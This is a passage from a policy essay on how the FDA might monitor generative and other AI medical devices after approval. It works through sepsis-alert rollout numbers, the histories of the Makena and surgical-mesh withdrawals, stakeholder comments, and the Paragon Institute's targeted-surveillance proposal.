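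The chat device gives 20,000 answers a month at one hospital, so collecting 30,000 takes six weeks there, or less than six hours across 200 hospitals. But clinicians would still need 2,500 hours to read them at five minutes each. Meanwhile, if the true rate of harmful answers is 1 in 10,000, the device gives about 400 of them a month across the 200 hospitals.

Also, 30,000 answers are not always 30,000 independent uses. If the device gives bad advice only to patients with weak kidneys, good results in other patients will not reveal the problem.

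A manufacturer can gather evidence from many patients before approval without exposing them to the device's output, by running the device silently on their data. Lenz lists this "shadow deployment" among the methods FDA is considering for premarket evaluation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has asked the agency for examples of when such evidence would be good enough to support its review. Shadow deployment would suit the sepsis alert well but a chat device less well, because a patient's second message depends on the answer to the first, and in a silent run the patient never sees an answer.

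### How many cases a fault can cost before anyone sees it

Suppose 200 hospitals like the invented one use the sepsis alert, and all install the update that lowers sensitivity from 80% to 65% in the group that makes up 4% of patients. Together they treat 4,000 septic patients from this group each month. If outcomes take 30 days to return, the update causes about 600 additional missed cases before the first results arrive.

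After that, detection can be quick, because a test needs only about 50 septic patients from the group, and the 200 hospitals see that many in about nine hours. Almost all the delay comes from waiting for outcomes, so collecting more data would not shorten it much.

The table shows how the total depends on the way hospitals release and check the update.

| Release and checking | Time until 50 cases have results | Extra missed cases by then |
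|---|---|---|
| All 200 hospitals, pooled results, every case confirmed | 30 days | 610 |
| All 200 hospitals, pooled results, each reviewing 500 charts a month | 38 days | 750 |
| All 200 hospitals, each working alone, every case confirmed | 3.5 months | 2,100 |
| 20 hospitals first, pooled results, every case confirmed | 34 days | 70 |
| Five hospitals first, pooled results, every case confirmed | 45 days | 23 |

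These totals include only the cases missed before detection. If all 200 hospitals have the update and take two weeks after detection to find the cause and return to the old version, they miss another 280 cases.

Releasing the update to five hospitals first prevents almost all of this harm, but it also delays good updates. The 200 hospitals together treat 100,000 septic patients a month. If the update instead raised sensitivity by one percentage point for everyone, holding it back from 195 hospitals for 45 days would lead to about 1,460 more missed cases. Releasing a bad update in stages prevents only about 590 missed cases. On these numbers alone, staging would be worthwhile only if most updates were bad.

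A 15-point fall across all patients, by contrast, would add 15,000 missed cases in the first 30 days. A release test should stop most updates that are this much worse before they harm patients, but it cannot stop one that works on the test records and fails on live data.

The release test could often catch the subgroup fault too. The 50 septic patients needed to find it could come from existing records, so no patient would have to miss an alert. The manufacturer would have to think of checking that group, but a hospital tracking a fixed list of groups would also miss any group it hadn't thought to include. When past records can reveal a fault, looking for it before release is better than waiting for evidence from new patients. Monitoring is needed for faults that past records cannot reveal, such as those caused by new equipment.

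### Whether anyone would act

A manufacturer has to produce evidence before it can sell its device. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer has the approval it wanted, and a bad result can only cost it money. The regulator also has to justify taking away a product that doctors and patients are using.

Experience with drugs shows that removing a product after approval can take years. FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval on early evidence, on condition that the manufacturer later confirms the benefit. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested its withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

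Devices have a similar history. In January 2012 FDA ordered safety studies under section 522 of surgical mesh placed through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. Most manufacturers stopped selling the mesh for this purpose instead of completing the studies. In April 2019, when many women already had the implants, the agency ordered the last two companies to stop selling them because the companies had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

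Many required studies do finish, and these two cases are among the worst. Software is easier to withdraw than an implant, because a manufacturer can often restore an earlier version within a day. But being able to withdraw a product quickly does not settle a dispute about whether to withdraw it. Makena stayed on sale for about four years after the bad result, while the company and the agency disagreed about what to do.

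Some observers already question who would act on a failing AI device. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates." Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening."

FDA could reduce the problem by deciding in advance how sales will depend on monitoring results. It might authorize a device for 20 hospitals and allow wider sale only after a set number of confirmed cases, or let the authorization lapse if the manufacturer does not deliver results by a fixed date. The manufacturer would then need evidence to expand or continue sales, as it does to win approval. But FDA might need new legal powers to make an authorization expire automatically.

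### Which harms are tolerable in the meantime

FDA's paper proposes judging a generative device's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures the consequences of a wrong output. The paper suggests that the amount of evidence and monitoring could vary with the risk. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much of either FDA would expect at each level, so a manufacturer could not use the scales to work out what it would have to provide.

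A device that drafts a letter for a doctor to check is a good candidate for less testing before approval. The doctor can often see its errors and can correct most of them before they reach a patient. A device that tells people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance is a poor candidate, because the patient may be unable to recognize a wrong answer and a month of monitoring data would arrive too late to help. The Chamber of Commerce makes a similar distinction between a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at a future appointment and one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

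Much also depends on what patients would have without the device. The faulty sepsis update still flags 65% of septic patients in the affected group, so they may be better off than at a hospital with no alert. But they are worse off than they were a month earlier, and nobody asked them to accept that. Offsetting their losses against other patients' gains hides this. A hospital that agrees to use a less-tested device should at least know which groups the manufacturer has not tested it on, so it can check those patients first or leave the device off for them.

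### What industry, hospitals and doctors want

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies commented on FDA's discussion paper. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, filed its comment on October 19, 2026. The Chamber warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful devices and discourage investment. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because a sharp boundary would encourage companies to design products that just qualify for the easier requirements. It also wants FDA to count harm from sending too many patients for care as well as too few.

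Hospitals and doctors have a financial interest too, since they do not have to pay for monitoring that manufacturers are required to do. Vaidya reports that provider groups consider the makers of generative tools best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. The American Hospital Association came closer to endorsing a trade when it earlier proposed streamlining clearance for manufacturers that submit detailed monitoring plans, as 24x7 reported.

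These positions are hard to reconcile. If hospitals want faster clearance in return for monitoring, someone has to do the monitoring, and manufacturers have resisted new duties. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, in an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers before and after approval were already sufficient for generative products. The American College of Radiology, whose members use many of the devices, in effect disagreed, saying that FDA needed to update its pathways.

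CTA, the trade group for consumer technology companies, told FDA in a letter that monitoring is one of the main concerns about generative AI in healthcare and one of the hardest to resolve, because there are few established protocols for who should monitor the tools or how. CTA concludes that FDA should avoid burdensome mandates and work through partnerships with industry. One could as easily conclude that FDA should not yet accept monitoring as a substitute for evidence gathered before approval, since a company can hardly offer monitoring in exchange for lighter review when nobody has agreed who should do it.

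Patients' groups mostly want more monitoring without giving up anything in return. In the 2025 comments on measuring AI devices in real use, MedTech Dive found that patients called for stronger reporting after release. Companies can fairly answer that extra reporting costs money and that expensive rules may keep useful devices off the market. This argument is stronger for a low-risk device than for one that could miss sepsis.

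### The Paragon Institute's proposal for targeted surveillance

In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a Paragon Health Institute paper, Coleman and Pencina (2025) propose monitoring only some devices to keep that cost down. They would add this monitoring to premarket testing, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. But they argue that a longer premarket review could keep lifesaving devices from patients and still miss faults that take time to appear.

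Their criterion is unpredictability, meaning that a device may give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or after a long interval. Devices that are both unpredictable and capable of meaningful harm would get one of two kinds of surveillance, and all others would stay under the existing rules.

**Periodic revalidation** is for devices whose design involves no randomness but whose outputs may change as they learn from new data. The device would repeat the manufacturer's original premarket tests, at intervals that lengthen if the results stay stable. Reusing labeled test data is cheap, and hospitals would not need data scientists to run the tests. The process would not expose patients' records to the manufacturer or the device's code to the hospital.

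Performance monitoring is for devices with built-in randomness, such as the chat device. Hospitals' records systems would log wrong outputs, including those that hurt nobody, as well as safety events and signs of decline. Hospitals that use the same device would share summary figures, but not individual records, in a common registry. Software would compare the hospitals and alert them, the manufacturer and, where appropriate, the FDA.

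The registry is the strongest part of the proposal. A hospital with outlying results might have a problem with its equipment or staff that no test of the software would reveal. Pooling data would also provide enough cases to detect rare harms and failures in small groups.

The criterion for choosing devices is harder to defend. By this definition any locked model is predictable, including the veterans' kidney-injury models and Mia, all of which went wrong without changing. Coleman and Pencina cite the Epic sepsis model as an infamous AI error, yet their framework might not have selected it for surveillance. However, they also count incomplete training data as a source of unpredictability, so some of these devices might qualify. A simpler rule would select devices by the harm they could do and how likely their surroundings are to change.

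Revalidation has a related weakness. A device that has learned something harmful may fail the original tests, but if only the hospital has changed, those tests will give the same result as before. Coleman and Pencina allow for further tests on hospitals' own data, which would be more valuable for a device like the sepsis alert.

Participation in the registry would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because a failure could expose them to lawsuits. In US law, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that it warned the doctor who chose the product. Coleman and Pencina think this defense would fail for many complex AI devices, because doctors cannot fully assess the risks. That gives a company a reason to find faults early, but it may also lead a cautious company to stay out, since a registry would create a record of what it knew and when.

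A mandatory registry would close that gap, but AdvaMed's objections to new requirements would apply fully to it. Hospitals might object too, because the proposal depends on their records and some of their labor. Coleman and Pencina answer that costly surveillance would favor rich hospitals over poor ones, and that FDA lacks the staff to do the work itself. Both points are reasonable, though Coleman and Pencina also have interests of their own. Coleman advises healthcare companies on new products and business models, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health, a hospital system that could take part in such a registry. They propose starting with small pilots among willing manufacturers and hospitals. These would test the software and data standards, but not whether reluctant companies would join.
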